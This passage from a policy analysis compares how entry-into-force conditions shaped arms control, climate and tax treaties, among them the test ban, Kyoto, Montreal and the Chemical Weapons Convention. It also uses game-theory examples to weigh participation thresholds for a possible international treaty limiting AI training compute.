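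Ramaker's own proposal, on 20 June, was the most elaborate. If some states on the list had still not ratified after five years but 75 states had, the treaty would take effect automatically unless one of those 75 asked for a conference. The conference could then bring it into force by a two-thirds vote, and any state that disliked the result could defer its membership until every state on the original list had ratified. States would have had to opt out of an early start, rather than opt in as they did under Tlatelolco. India, Israel, Japan and the United States showed interest, but China, Pakistan, Russia and the United Kingdom rejected the proposal.

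Agreement probably did not require such a strict clause. Johnson thinks that China, Russia and the United Kingdom would all have signed something a little more flexible. Her evidence includes a former American official's memory of a message from Moscow suggesting that the five nuclear powers conclude the treaty among themselves and then open it to others. That account is second-hand, and Johnson adds the caution "if true". She also reports that London told Weston to be more flexible at the end of June, after Bill Clinton had raised the matter with John Major at a summit in Lyon. By then the text was almost closed, and the Americans feared that reopening it would unravel the whole treaty.

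The British had expected a strict clause to reassure Pakistan, whose signature would then isolate India. Pakistan voted for the treaty in the General Assembly but said it would not sign until its regional situation allowed, which diplomats took to mean until India signed.

### Where the test ban stands in 2026

Bill Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty on 24 September 1996 (Council on Foreign Relations, *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*). The US Senate voted against ratifying it in 1999.

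At the end of 2008, 148 states had ratified the treaty, but nine of the 44 whose ratification it requires had not. In July 2026 Tonga became the 179th state to ratify, according to *Tonga ratifies CTBT, completing Treaty universalisation in Pacific region* (2026) by CTBTO, the organisation set up to run the treaty. Nine of the 44 were still missing, because Indonesia ratified in 2012 but Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Of the eight besides Russia, India, North Korea and Pakistan have never signed, and China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified.

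Some of the holdouts are waiting for each other. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American think tank, quotes a prediction that China would probably ratify if the United States did. Reaching Critical Will's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty languishes amidst geopolitical standoffs* records Egypt's explanation that nobody can sensibly call for the treaty's entry into force without also dealing with the states outside the NPT, presumably Israel above all. A draft declaration for the 2025 conference of the treaty's supporters, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025), expressed regret at the lack of tangible progress since 2023 towards ratification by the remaining nuclear powers.

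Lawyers and diplomats have kept looking for a way around the Annex 2 list. Carlson (2019) includes a waiver among the options, and Koplow (2017) proposes that willing states waive the list through a separate agreement, modelled on the 1994 agreement that rescued the Law of the Sea Convention.

The test ban treaty has had some effect without being in force. North Korea is the only country known to have carried out a nuclear explosion since India and Pakistan did in 1998. States began building the treaty's monitoring network without waiting for the last ratifications, and it detected the first North Korean test in 2006. But the other nuclear states refrain from testing under voluntary moratoria that they can end at any time. Lederer (2026) reported in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* that the United States and Russia had both threatened in late 2025 to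 resume testing.

### Kyoto and the Russian veto

The Kyoto Protocol, adopted in December 1997, set emission targets for industrialised countries. The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Kyoto Protocol to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* gives two conditions for the protocol's entry into force. At least 55 parties to the UN climate convention had to ratify it, and they had to include industrialised countries that together produced at least 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The protocol would take effect on the ninetieth day after both conditions were met.

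When governments agreed on this formula, no single country could block the protocol. The United States had 36 percent of the relevant emissions and Russia 17 percent, according to the Sun Journal, so the protocol could start if one of them stayed out, but not if both did. When George W. Bush withdrew American support in 2001, only 64 percent was left, and without Russia that would have dropped to 47. This gave Russia a veto that nobody had intended. Japan, with about 8.5 percent, nearly had one too, since it could have blocked the protocol if just one or two small countries also stayed out.

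Both countries used their position to gain more credit for carbon absorbed by their forests while governments were still negotiating how much each country would get. Japan secured a generous allowance in July 2001. At Marrakesh that November, Russia got its limit on this credit raised from 17.6 to 33 million tonnes of carbon a year.

The Kyoto Protocol reached the required 55 states when Iceland ratified in May 2002, but it still had to meet its emissions requirement, which in practice meant that Russia had to ratify. In May 2004 the European Union agreed to terms for Russia's entry to the World Trade Organization. Vladimir Putin said that the EU had met Russia halfway and that this would help the protocol. Russia ratified in November, and the protocol entered into force on 16 February 2005. It is hard to tell how much the EU conceded for Russia's ratification, because the EU had its own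 reasons for wanting Russia in the WTO, and Russia did not join until 2012.

Ratification required very little of Russia. Its target was to keep emissions at the 1990 level, and they had already fallen by about a third when the Soviet economy collapsed. The condition for entry into force also used 1990 figures, so Russia's bargaining power came from the emissions of factories that had since closed. A compute treaty that counted chips as of some past year could give similar bargaining power to a country that had since fallen behind.

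The Kyoto Protocol bound 128 parties on its first day in force, including thirty industrialised countries with emissions targets, according to Scoop's *Kyoto Protocol to enter into force 16 February 2005*. Its condition for entry into force had delayed the treaty by years without bringing in the largest emitter, the country that mattered most.

### Amount A and the American veto

The OECD's tax convention gives one country a veto by design, although its entry condition does not name that country. The convention is meant to let governments tax some of the profits of the largest multinationals where their customers are. *The Multilateral Convention to Implement Amount A of Pillar One* defines the taxable share, called Amount A, as a quarter of a group's profit above 10 percent of its revenue. A company with €30 billion in revenue and €6 billion in profit would therefore have €750 million to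 divide among its markets, before adjustments.

The convention needs ratification by at least 30 states that are home to at least 60 percent of the parent companies expected to be in scope. An annex converts this share into points. OECD Pillars' *OECD releases Pillar One Amount A Multilateral Convention* reports that the convention needs 600 of about 1,000 points and that the United States has 486. All other countries have about 514 combined, so the convention cannot enter into force without the United States. Once the threshold is met, the states that have ratified choose the date of entry into force.

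There is a practical case for this condition. If other countries began taxing a share of American companies' profits while the United States still taxed the same money, the companies would pay twice, which much of the convention is meant to prevent. But the condition also made the convention depend on a two-thirds vote in the US Senate.

The OECD published the text of the Pillar One convention in October 2023 but did not open it for signature because Brazil, Colombia and India still disagreed with parts of it, according to Taylor Wessing's *OECD publishes Pillar One convention*. Governments missed their 2024 deadline for finishing it. In January 2025, Donald Trump declared that earlier American commitments on the OECD tax deal had no force in the United States. By April 2026, according to EY's *OECD releases 'Secretary-General Tax Report'* (2026), members wanted to resume talks on taxing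 the digital economy but had no timetable.

A holdout has little reason to ratify a treaty if it can get the benefits by other means, and the United States has in the meantime obtained some of what the convention would have given it. The convention would have required parties to drop their digital services taxes, which mostly hit American technology companies. The United States has instead used trade threats against those taxes, and Canada gave up its tax in June 2025 to keep trade talks going.

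### Five navies in 1922

The Washington Naval Treaty had the strictest type of condition, since it took effect only when all five signatories (the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy) had deposited their ratifications. They signed it on 6 February 1922, and it entered into force on 17 August 1923.

The treaty capped each navy's total tonnage of capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers. The United States and Britain could each have 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. It also required the three largest navies to scrap dozens of ships they had already built or started. These terms were demanding, and any of the five countries could have stopped the treaty from taking effect.

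The hard bargaining took place before anyone signed. Japan wanted 70 percent of the American tonnage and settled for 60. In return it kept the new battleship *Mutsu*, which the Americans had wanted scrapped, and got a promise from the United States and Britain not to build new fortifications on most of their western Pacific islands. Japan might have got more if American codebreakers had not been reading Tokyo's instructions to its delegates, which showed how far it would retreat. France accepted a low limit on battleships only after the others gave up on limiting the total tonnage of cruisers and submarines.

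France was the last to ratify, in the summer of 1923. Many French politicians resented parity with Italy, but by then the text was settled, and the delay brought France no further concessions.

The other countries did not keep building while they waited. The US Navy stopped work on most of its unfinished battleships two days after the signing and formally cancelled them on the day the treaty took effect. Governments thus took the reversible step early and left the irreversible one until everyone was bound. For compute, pausing a training run would be the reversible step and dismantling a data centre the irreversible one.

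The five naval powers had strong reasons to ratify. None of them could comfortably afford their arms race after the First World War, and a battleship under construction is difficult to hide. They also had no serious naval rival outside the group, because Germany was disarmed and Soviet Russia was exhausted by civil war. The limits on battleships held until the end of 1936, two years after Japan gave notice that it would leave, but in the meantime the competition moved to cruisers.

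### The Montreal Protocol and the Paris Agreement

The Montreal Protocol limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Governments adopted it on 16 September 1987 and set it to start on 1 January 1989, provided that at least eleven countries had ratified it and together accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of these chemicals. If they met that condition later, the treaty would start ninety days afterward.

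American negotiators had asked for about 90 percent because they did not want their own chemical companies to face limits while foreign competitors carried on. But that rule would have let any country with more than a tenth of world consumption block the protocol, and Japan and the Soviet Union each had roughly that much. At two-thirds, only states that together had more than a third of world consumption could block it. By the starting date, 29 states and the European Community had ratified, with roughly four-fifths of consumption, so the protocol began on schedule. Since then it has phased out more than 98 percent of the consumption of ozone-depleting substances, according to C2ES's *The Montreal Protocol*.

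Reluctant countries did get concessions under the Montreal Protocol. The Soviet Union was allowed to finish factories it had already planned, and developing countries got ten extra years to comply. China and India stayed out at first. Their consumption was too small to affect the entry condition, but it was growing fast enough to undo everyone else's cuts. In 1990 the parties created a fund to help poorer countries switch to other chemicals, with $160 million for the first three years and another $80 million if China and India joined. Both had joined by 1992. A threshold that no country can block alone therefore still leaves outsiders some leverage, since China and India could ask for money even though they could not stop the protocol.

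Non-parties also faced a cost, because members had to stop buying the controlled chemicals from them.

The Paris Agreement reused Kyoto's two numbers, but its 55 percent referred to the whole world's emissions. China accounted for about 20 percent and the United States about 18, so the other countries could in principle have met the condition even if both had refused to join.

Governments adopted the Paris Agreement on 12 December 2015. The United States and China ratified together on 3 September 2016, and India followed on 2 October. The European Union risked missing the first meeting of the parties, so it agreed to ratify before all its members had finished their own procedures. Its ratification on 5 October took the total past 55 percent of global emissions, and the agreement entered into force on 4 November. A country that joins late may lose influence when a treaty can start without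 it, whereas Kyoto's condition had rewarded Russia for being late.

Four days after the Paris Agreement took effect, Americans elected Donald Trump. *How the Montreal Protocol Saved the World* records that the United States left in 2020, returned in 2021 and left again on 27 January 2026. The agreement remains in force for its other parties. Under Article 55 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty does not lapse just because its membership falls below the level required for it to take effect, unless the text provides otherwise. An entry condition therefore protects a state from going first, but not from a rival leaving later.

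### Why three of them started quickly

| Treaty | Entry condition | Time from adoption to start | Who could block it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | All 5 signatories | 18 months | Each of the 5 |
| Montreal | 11 ratifications and two-thirds of world consumption | 15 months | Probably nobody |
| Paris | 55 parties and 55% of world emissions | 11 months | Nobody |
| Kyoto | 55 parties and 55% of industrialised countries' emissions | 7 years | Nobody at first, then Russia |
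| Test ban | 44 named states | Not in force after 30 years | Each of the 44 |
| Amount A | 30 states and 600 of about 1,000 points | Not yet open for signature | The United States |

A treaty is less likely to enter into force when more states can veto it. If each indispensable state has a 95 percent chance of ratifying, and they decide independently, five of them will all ratify about 77 percent of the time and 44 of them only about 10 percent of the time. Real governments watch each other, so these figures are only a rough guide. The number of vetoes also cannot fully explain the outcomes in the table, because the Washington treaty succeeded although five states could veto it, while Amount A is stuck even though only one can.

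The bigger difference is whether the indispensable states wanted the treaty. All five naval powers wanted to stop the arms race, even if they disliked their own quotas. India had said for months that it would reject the test ban, but the drafters still put it on the list of states that had to ratify. The United States helped draft Amount A, but there were never enough votes in the Senate to ratify it. A cautious drafter could have seen both problems before settling the conditions for entry into force.

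Whether a holdout can win concessions depends on whether it wants something the others will give. Russia did, because it had little against the Kyoto Protocol and could gain from being asked to ratify it. India wanted a timetable for nuclear disarmament, which the nuclear powers would never give, so its veto blocked the test-ban treaty without winning the timetable. A country that held out on a compute treaty for chips or money would be a nuisance, but one that believed advanced AI was essential to its security might refuse any offer.

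Delay also gives governments time to change their minds. The United States abandoned the Kyoto Protocol after a change of president, and Russia revoked its ratification of the test ban treaty after 23 years. The three quick treaties left much less time for such reversals.

Six treaties are a small sample, and the Paris Agreement is the least useful of them as a guide to a compute treaty. It lets each country choose its own emissions target and does not penalise a country for missing it, so ratifying it committed countries to little. The Washington treaty is much closer to a cap on training runs, since it made governments give up weapons they were already building. Waiting for all five of the governments it needed was workable because all of them were willing to sign.

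## What happened when treaties started without some important states?

Four arms control treaties entered into force before some governments that had the weapons, or could have built them, had joined. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 and the NPT of 1968 required ratification by three named nuclear powers, while the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons of 2017 required only a set number of ratifications, from any states.

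| Treaty | Entry condition | Opened for signature | In force | Important states outside on the first day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban | US, UK and Soviet Union | Aug 1963 | 10 Oct 1963 | France, China |
| Non-Proliferation | The same three and 40 others | 1 Jul 1968 | 5 Mar 1970 | France, China, India, Israel, West Germany, Japan |
| Chemical Weapons | Any 65 states | 13 Jan 1993 | 29 Apr 1997 | Russia, Iran, Iraq, Syria, Libya, North Korea, Egypt, Israel |
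| Nuclear prohibition | Any 50 states | 20 Sep 2017 | 22 Jan 2021 | All nine nuclear-armed states |

A treaty that starts without some important states may change what its own parties do, bring outsiders in later, or change how outsiders behave even if they never join. Few treaties do all three, so these effects are best considered separately.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Senate's deadline

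The Chemical Weapons Convention bans making, stockpiling and using chemical weapons, and requires its parties to destroy any they have. Under its entry clause (reproduced in the US Department of State's *Article XXI Entry into Force*), the convention would take effect 180 days after the 65th ratification, but no sooner than two years after it opened for signature. Each state that joined later would be bound 30 days after it ratified.

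Hungary became the 65th state to ratify the Chemical Weapons Convention on 31 October 1996, according to Verdragenbank's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database. That set the treaty to enter into force on 29 April 1997, although neither the United States nor Russia, which had by far the largest stockpiles, had yet ratified it.

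The US Senate had delayed action on the Chemical Weapons Convention since 1993, and the Clinton administration called off a vote in September 1996 because it expected to lose. Hungary's ratification seven weeks later set a date for the convention to take effect, with or without the United States. Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Ratifies CWC* (1997) quotes Secretary of State Madeleine Albright's warning about missing that date. The United States could not supply inspectors to the new Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) or sit on its governing board, and its chemical industry would lose $600 million of business a year. The industry stood to lose business because the convention requires parties to restrict trade in certain chemicals with non-parties. In the Congressional Record (1997), a supporter of the convention called this ironic, since American negotiators had fought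 for those restrictions to put pressure on "rogue states".

These penalties were milder than they sounded. A large part of the trade ban, covering ingredients that also have industrial uses, did not begin until April 2000, and a state that joined a few months late could still get a say and nominate inspectors. In *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Spring (1997) called the April deadline "artificial", with some justification. But the administration could not move the date, and a latecomer would miss the first meetings, when members hired staff and settled how inspections would work.

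Opponents of the Chemical Weapons Convention tried to make American ratification wait for other states. One proposal would have stopped the president from completing ratification until Russia had ratified and ended all its chemical weapons activities. Another would have made the United States wait for every state with an offensive chemical weapons programme, including China, North Korea, Libya, Syria, Iran and Iraq. Senator Jeff Bingaman objected in the Congressional Record's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997) that waiting for Russia would make American policy hostage to hardliners in the Duma, Russia's lower house of parliament, and give them an excuse not to ratify. The Senate rejected both proposals, the second by 71 votes to 29 according to ProPublica's *Senate Vote 46*. On 24 April it approved the convention by 74 votes to 26, seven more than the two-thirds it needed.

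The deadline probably explains the timing of the Senate's April 1997 vote better than it explains the result. The Senate attached 28 conditions that the administration could accept. Trent Lott, the Republican majority leader, supported the convention only after Clinton promised in writing to be ready to withdraw if it harmed vital national security interests, a letter that The Independent credited with swinging his vote. Most importantly, ratification required almost no new sacrifice from the American military. Bingaman told his colleagues that, unlike every other treaty he had seen in the Senate, this one required the country to give up only capabilities it had already decided to give up, because the Reagan administration had chosen to destroy the stockpile.

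Other governments also hurried to ratify. In the Dutch database, ten states ratified in the six months between Hungary's ratification and 24 April, and twelve more, including the United States, China and South Korea, followed from 25 to 28 April. A smaller rush came before the wider trade ban began on 29 April 2000. Six states joined in the eleven weeks before the ban, compared with eight in all of 1999, although three of the six joined too late to be parties when it began. The arms control researcher Jean Pascal Zanders argued that for many developing countries with few military worries, the convention's provisions on trade and technology may be the only reason to join.

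### Russia and the states that stayed out

The day after the Senate's vote, Russia's Duma voted to postpone ratification because of "very difficult economic conditions" (RFE/RL, 1997). But it also passed a law on destroying chemical weapons that day, and it said in a statement circulated by the United Nations (1997) that it hoped to ratify in the autumn. The excuse was believable, since Russia had about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons to destroy and very little money.

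Boris Yeltsin argued for joining the Chemical Weapons Convention in a message to the Duma on 24 October, which the OPCW published as *Address by the President of the Russian Federation to the State Duma* (1997). Russia would have to destroy its chemical weapons anyway, he wrote, but outside the convention it would have to do so alone and under economic sanctions. As a member, he argued, it could influence the timetable for destruction and get foreign help, which he wanted to cover at least a fifth of the cost. The Duma approved the convention on 31 October by 288 votes to 75.

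Russia deposited its ratification on 5 November, which made it a party on 5 December, the last day of the OPCW's second conference (Disarmament Diplomacy, *Russian CWC Ratification*, 1997). If it had ratified a day later, it would have missed the conference. Pakistan, Jordan and Iran had all joined in the previous nine days, so they too may have hurried to join before the conference ended.

The convention's effect on what its parties did is harder to measure. Russia finished destroying its stockpile in 2017 (OPCW 2017) and the United States in 2023. Both had meant to do it anyway, so the convention mostly added deadlines, inspections and, in Russia's case, foreign money. The effect on India is clearer. India had told Pakistan in 1992 that it had no chemical weapons, but after the convention entered into force it declared a stockpile and destroyed it.

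The Chemical Weapons Convention's early start changed little for states that really wanted chemical weapons. Egypt, Israel and North Korea are still not parties. Syria stayed out and kept its arsenal, and in August 2013 it killed hundreds of people with sarin near Damascus. It joined the next month to avoid American air strikes, but used chemical weapons again after joining.

### The test ban that France and China ignored

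The Partial Test Ban Treaty forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but allows them underground. The United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union wrote it in Moscow and signed it on 5 August 1963. It entered into force only 66 days later, on 10 October, according to the NUS Centre for International Law's *1963 Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*.

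The three powers moved their tests underground. *Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, an encyclopaedia article, says the treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but American and Soviet weapons development continued unabated. Each country carried out hundreds more tests.

More than a hundred other states joined the treaty, though hardly any of them had nuclear weapons to test. France and China never signed. China exploded its first atomic bomb in October 1964 and its first hydrogen bomb in 1967, and France followed with a hydrogen bomb in 1968. These were among more than sixty atmospheric tests that the two countries carried out after the treaty took effect.

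France and China both eventually stopped testing in the atmosphere without joining the treaty. France moved its tests underground after 1974, by which time Australia and New Zealand had taken it to the International Court of Justice, and China's last atmospheric test was in October 1980. The treaty probably helped by making atmospheric testing look like something respectable powers had given up. But it did not slow either country down while it was catching up. By the time they stopped, both had hydrogen bombs and knew how to test underground, so they gave up much less by stopping than they would have in 1963.

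The three parties could tolerate this because they were still developing weapons through underground tests. Under a cap on training compute, developers could keep advancing only by improving their algorithms.

Naming the three powers also gave them lasting control over changes to the treaty. *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)* explains that any amendment needs a majority of the parties, including all three. In 1988, Mexico and five other countries proposed extending the ban to underground tests. A conference considered the proposal in 1991, but the United States and the United Kingdom opposed it, and it was not adopted.

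### The Non-Proliferation Treaty before 1992

The NPT lets a state keep nuclear weapons only if it had tested one before 1967. France and China both qualified, so either could have joined without disarming, but neither did until 1992.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty most affected its industrialised parties without nuclear weapons. West Germany and Italy ratified it in 1975 and Japan in 1976, and all three accepted inspections of their civilian nuclear industries. In 1963, John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but nine have them today. American promises to defend allies must account for part of the difference, though nobody can say exactly how much. The treaty had less effect on its nuclear-armed parties. They promised to negotiate on disarmament, but the world's arsenals grew from under 40,000 warheads in 1970 to about 70,000 in the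 mid-1980s.

France said in 1968 that it would behave as if it had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In the 1970s it agreed to sell plutonium-extraction plants to South Korea and Pakistan, which could have used them to make bombs, but dropped both deals under American pressure. China denounced the treaty at first and is widely reported to have given Pakistan a bomb design in the early 1980s. While outside the treaty, France followed its rules only roughly, and China hardly followed them at all until its policy began to change later in the 1980s.

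France and China joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1992, 22 years after it started without them. They may have been influenced by the end of the Cold War, the discovery of a secret weapons programme in Iraq, which was an NPT member, or the 1995 decision on whether to extend the treaty, in which only members could vote. The first two had nothing to do with how the treaty started. South Africa joined in 1991 after secretly building and dismantling six nuclear bombs. India, Israel and Pakistan have never joined, and North Korea joined in 1985 but announced its withdrawal in 2003.

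The early start mattered most because it put obligations in place years sooner. If the NPT had waited for France and China, and both had still joined in 1992, West Germany and Japan would have had no obligations under it until then.

### A nuclear ban without nuclear powers

Unlike the NPT, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons bans nuclear weapons for everyone. None of the nine nuclear-armed states took part in the negotiations. After 122 states voted for the text in July 2017, the United States, the United Kingdom and France said they did not intend ever to join. Honduras supplied the 50th ratification in October 2020, and the treaty entered into force 90 days later.

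The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons now has more than 70 parties, but they had little to change because they had already renounced nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. No nuclear-armed state or NATO member has joined. China's arsenal grew from about 350 warheads in 2021 to about 600 in 2025, and the other nuclear powers are all modernising theirs.

Supporters hope that the ban will gradually make nuclear weapons disreputable, and some banks and pension funds cite the ban when they refuse to invest in companies that make the weapons. In 2020, the United States was worried enough about the treaty to urge some states to withdraw their ratifications. But there is no sign yet that the treaty has changed any nuclear power's weapons policy.

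### What comparing these treaties can prove

Comparing these four treaties with the six that waited for particular states does not reliably show which entry condition works better. Governments choose the condition knowing roughly who is willing to join, so the condition and the outcome often have the same cause. India's reluctance, for example, led to both the strict condition in the 1996 nuclear test ban and the deadlock that followed. The nuclear powers' hostility to the 2017 nuclear weapons ban explains why its drafters did not require any of them to join before it took effect, and also why none has joined.

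The bias can also make strict clauses look better than they are. The Partial Test Ban Treaty entered into force 66 days after signing because it required ratification only by the three states that had just written it.

Drafters also use demanding conditions more for some subjects than for others. The undergraduate paper *Explaining Variations in Treaty Entry into Force Thresholds* (Diallo 2014) sorted 74 treaties by whether they needed ratification by particular states or groups of states, or only by a certain number of states. Only one of the 21 human rights treaties had the first, more demanding kind of condition, while all six trade agreements did. Among the 20 security treaties, nearly all of those with demanding conditions dealt with nuclear weapons. Diallo argues that states insist on wide participation when others could take advantage of their restraint. Diallo coded the treaties alone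 and had to make a few judgment calls, so the exact shares are not very reliable. But if the pattern holds, treaties with strict conditions may start late partly because they deal with harder problems.

The closest thing to a statistical test is a 2012 study by Leinaweaver, described in *The Participation Dilemma*, a survey of research on environmental treaties (Bellelli, Aftab and Scarpa, 2022). Leinaweaver examined 55 agreements and found that those with precise targets and a participation threshold tended to attract more ratifications, perhaps because a threshold makes everyone's commitment more credible. This is some evidence for waiting, but it measures how many states ratified, not whether the important ones did, and drafters may have put thresholds in treaties they already expected many states to join. *The Participation Dilemma* also warns that treaty databases record few details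 of treaty design, so most studies cover either few agreements or few features.

Böhmelt and Butkutė (2017), in *The Self-Selection of Democracies into Treaty Design*, argue that democratic leaders expect trouble at home if they break a legally demanding treaty and consider this before committing to one. The states in a strict treaty may therefore differ from those in a loose one before either treaty has had any effect.

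Experiments avoid some of these difficulties, because the researchers set the costs and benefits themselves. In *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements*, McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund (2015) had players vote on how many of them must join before an agreement took effect. The rule worked very well when the best outcome required everyone to join. When it required only some of the players, they often blocked worthwhile agreements, possibly because they thought it unfair that others could benefit without joining. Legislators may react similarly. Jesse Helms, who led the Senate opposition to the Chemical Weapons Convention, complained, among other things, that it was "not global".

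Timing within a single treaty is better evidence than comparisons between treaties, because the entry-into-force clause stays the same while the date approaches. Twelve states ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in the last four days before it started, which is hard to explain without the start date. This shows that a fixed date can hurry governments already inclined to join if they would lose something by missing it, but not that they would otherwise have stayed out. If the convention had also required Russia's ratification, it could not have started before May 1998, even if Russia had ratified on the day it actually did. The delay could have been longer, because without an approaching start date both the US Senate and the Russian Duma would have found it easier to put off their votes.

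A treaty can survive without a major state, as the NPT did for 22 years before France and China joined. But the Partial Test Ban shows that starting early does not guarantee that rivals will join later.

Another reason to be careful about applying these cases to compute is that the early members of all four treaties mostly gave up things they no longer wanted or had never had. The United States was already scrapping its chemical weapons, the test-ban powers could keep testing underground, the NPT's nuclear members kept their arsenals, and the members of the 2017 ban had no nuclear weapons. This may be why they were willing to start early. A country with frontier developers would give up much more if it capped its training runs while a rival carried on. Japan is perhaps the nearest precedent, because it renounced nuclear weapons under the NPT in 1976 while China had them and was still outside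 the treaty. But Japan also had a defence treaty with the United States.

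## What does game theory say about how many states to wait for?

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A model can change the number of states that must join a treaty while keeping the states and their interests the same, which the treaty record does not allow. Economists have used game theory this way since the early 1990s, mostly for treaties on climate and other environmental problems.

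### Five identical states

Suppose n states could each limit their own AI training. A state that does so loses c, perhaps in growth or military power, but lowers the risk for every state, itself included, which is worth b to each. The loss is larger than the benefit to any one state but smaller than the total benefit to all n, so b < c < nb.

In this model, no state will limit itself alone, because it would give up c and gain only b. The same is true if others have already acted. When k states limit themselves, each of them gets kb − c and each of the rest gets kb, so another state that joined them would still lose c − b. No state takes part, even though all n would be better off if they all did.

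A minimum participation threshold can solve this. If the threshold is m states, the state whose signature would bring the total to m decides whether there is any restraint at all. It gets mb − c if it signs and nothing if it refuses, so it gains by signing whenever mb exceeds c.

In an example with five states, each member gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 1 and bears a cost of 3. With a threshold of five, each state gets 5 − 3 = 2, and any refusal stops the treaty, so no state gains by refusing. With a threshold of four, the four members get 4 − 3 = 1 each, while the fifth state gets 4 and bears no cost. The fifth state will not join later either, because joining would cost it 3 and bring it only 1 more. With a threshold of three, members only break even. National activation is equivalent to a threshold of one, and a state that started alone in this example would lose 2.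 Most of the states that started early under the Treaty of Tlatelolco had little to give up, so their cost, c, was very small.

Waiting for all five states is the best choice in this example. It produces a total gain of 10, against 8 for a treaty of four, and makes it clear that every state has to take part. With a threshold of four, every state would like to be the one left out, and several may hold back at once. If they cannot agree on who stays out, the game has an equilibrium (a situation in which no state gains by changing only its own choice) where each state joins with a probability of two-thirds. The treaty then reaches four members only 46 percent of the time.

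No world government can make states keep a treaty, so it has to be self-enforcing. The economist Scott Barrett published an influential analysis of such treaties in 1994. *Model of an International Environmental Agreement among Asymmetric Nations* (2010), a paper in the same tradition, gives the central condition, internal stability, which requires each member to do better inside the agreement than outside. In the standard model, only small groups meet that condition, because the temptation to leave grows as more states sign. Finus (2004), in *Modesty pays*, points out that this model cannot explain the wide membership of the Montreal Protocol. Finus lists six additions from later research, including minimum participation clauses, payments between states and links to other issues.

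States that would like to free-ride may still agree to such a clause. *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties* (Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice, 2009) models countries that choose the threshold before they decide whether to sign. The five-state example shows why they might choose a high one. A state that does not know whether it will be the outsider can expect an average payoff of 8/5 = 1.6 from a threshold of four, but 2 from a threshold of five. A state that was sure of staying out would vote for four, which would give it a payoff of 4. Carraro and colleagues also found that countries may agree on a threshold even when some of them do not intend to sign.

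### Unequal states and uncertain ratification

The case for waiting weakens when the states differ. If one state's cost is 6 rather than 3, it gets 5 − 6 = −1 under a threshold of five, so it refuses to join and the treaty fails. A threshold of four still works. The other four states get 4 − 3 = 1 each, and they no longer compete to be the outsider, because everyone knows the high-cost state will stay out.

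The other four could also pay the reluctant state to join. With a threshold of five, it needs a little more than 1 to come out ahead, and the others together stand to gain 8, so a deal should be possible. But the reluctant state has a veto and could ask for most of the 8, much as Russia used its veto over the Kyoto Protocol. With a threshold of four, it already gets 4 without joining and would want at least 5 to join. The others would gain only 4 from its restraint, so they would leave it out. A strict threshold makes it easier in principle to pay a reluctant state to join, but risks leaving no treaty if the bargaining fails.

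Weikard, Wangler and Freytag (2015), in *Minimum Participation Rules with Heterogeneous Countries*, examined the choice of threshold among unequal countries, including thresholds that count contributions rather than members. *Minimum Participation Rules in International Environmental Agreements* (2016) surveyed climate delegates worldwide and found that small countries with little bargaining power tended to favour large membership requirements. That fits the model, since a small country's signature matters more when the treaty needs nearly everyone.

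Even a willing government can fail to ratify, because it loses an election or a vote in parliament. If each of the five identical states independently ratifies with a probability of 0.8, all five do so 33 percent of the time (0.8^5), and at least four do so 74 percent of the time. The average gain per state is then about 0.66 with a threshold of five and 1.31 with a threshold of four. Waiting for all five, which was best when every state was certain to ratify, is now worth half as much as waiting for four. Each state would need a 94 percent chance of ratifying for a threshold of five to be met as often as a threshold of four is met at 80 percent.

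These figures again treat the governments' decisions as independent, but a serious AI accident or a crisis between the United States and China would affect them all. Suppose relations are good half the time, when each state has a 0.95 probability of ratifying, and bad the other half, when the probability is 0.65. The average is still 0.8, but all five now ratify 44 percent of the time and at least four ratify 70 percent of the time. If all five always made the same decision, either threshold would be met 80 percent of the time and there would be no reason to prefer four.

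The probability that a state ratifies may also depend on the threshold. A state whose signature is essential has a strong reason to ratify, while a state the treaty can do without may wait to see whether the others go ahead. If lowering the threshold cut each state's probability from 0.8 to the two-thirds in the earlier equilibrium, a treaty requiring four of the five states would have a 46 percent chance of starting, rather than 74 percent. That is still higher than the 33 percent for a treaty requiring all five, but the gap is much smaller.

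de Meza, Black and Levi (1993), in *Creating a good atmosphere*, analysed ratification levels for a treaty on greenhouse gases. They found that the best level changes fairly little with circumstances, and that a large number of countries may improve a treaty's prospects. The second finding is surprising at first, since more countries mean more possible holdouts. A likely reason is that the share of countries that ratify becomes more predictable as their number grows. With 50 states and a probability of 0.8 each, at least 70 percent of them ratify about 97 percent of the time. With five states, meeting the same 70 percent requirement takes four ratifications, which happens only 74 percent of the time. A compute treaty has few essential states, so it cannot rely on averages in this way.

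### Free-riding, racing and assurance

In an arms race, an outsider harms the members as well as failing to help them, because it gains ground while they stand still. Suppose that each outsider reduces every member's payoff by r. The members of a four-state treaty each get 4 − 3 − r, or 1 − r, so joining is worthwhile only if r is below 1. If r is 1.5, each would lose 0.5, and none of them should sign. A threshold of five still gives each state 2, because it leaves nobody outside. With r at 1.5, a country that activated the treaty alone would face four outsiders and lose 8.

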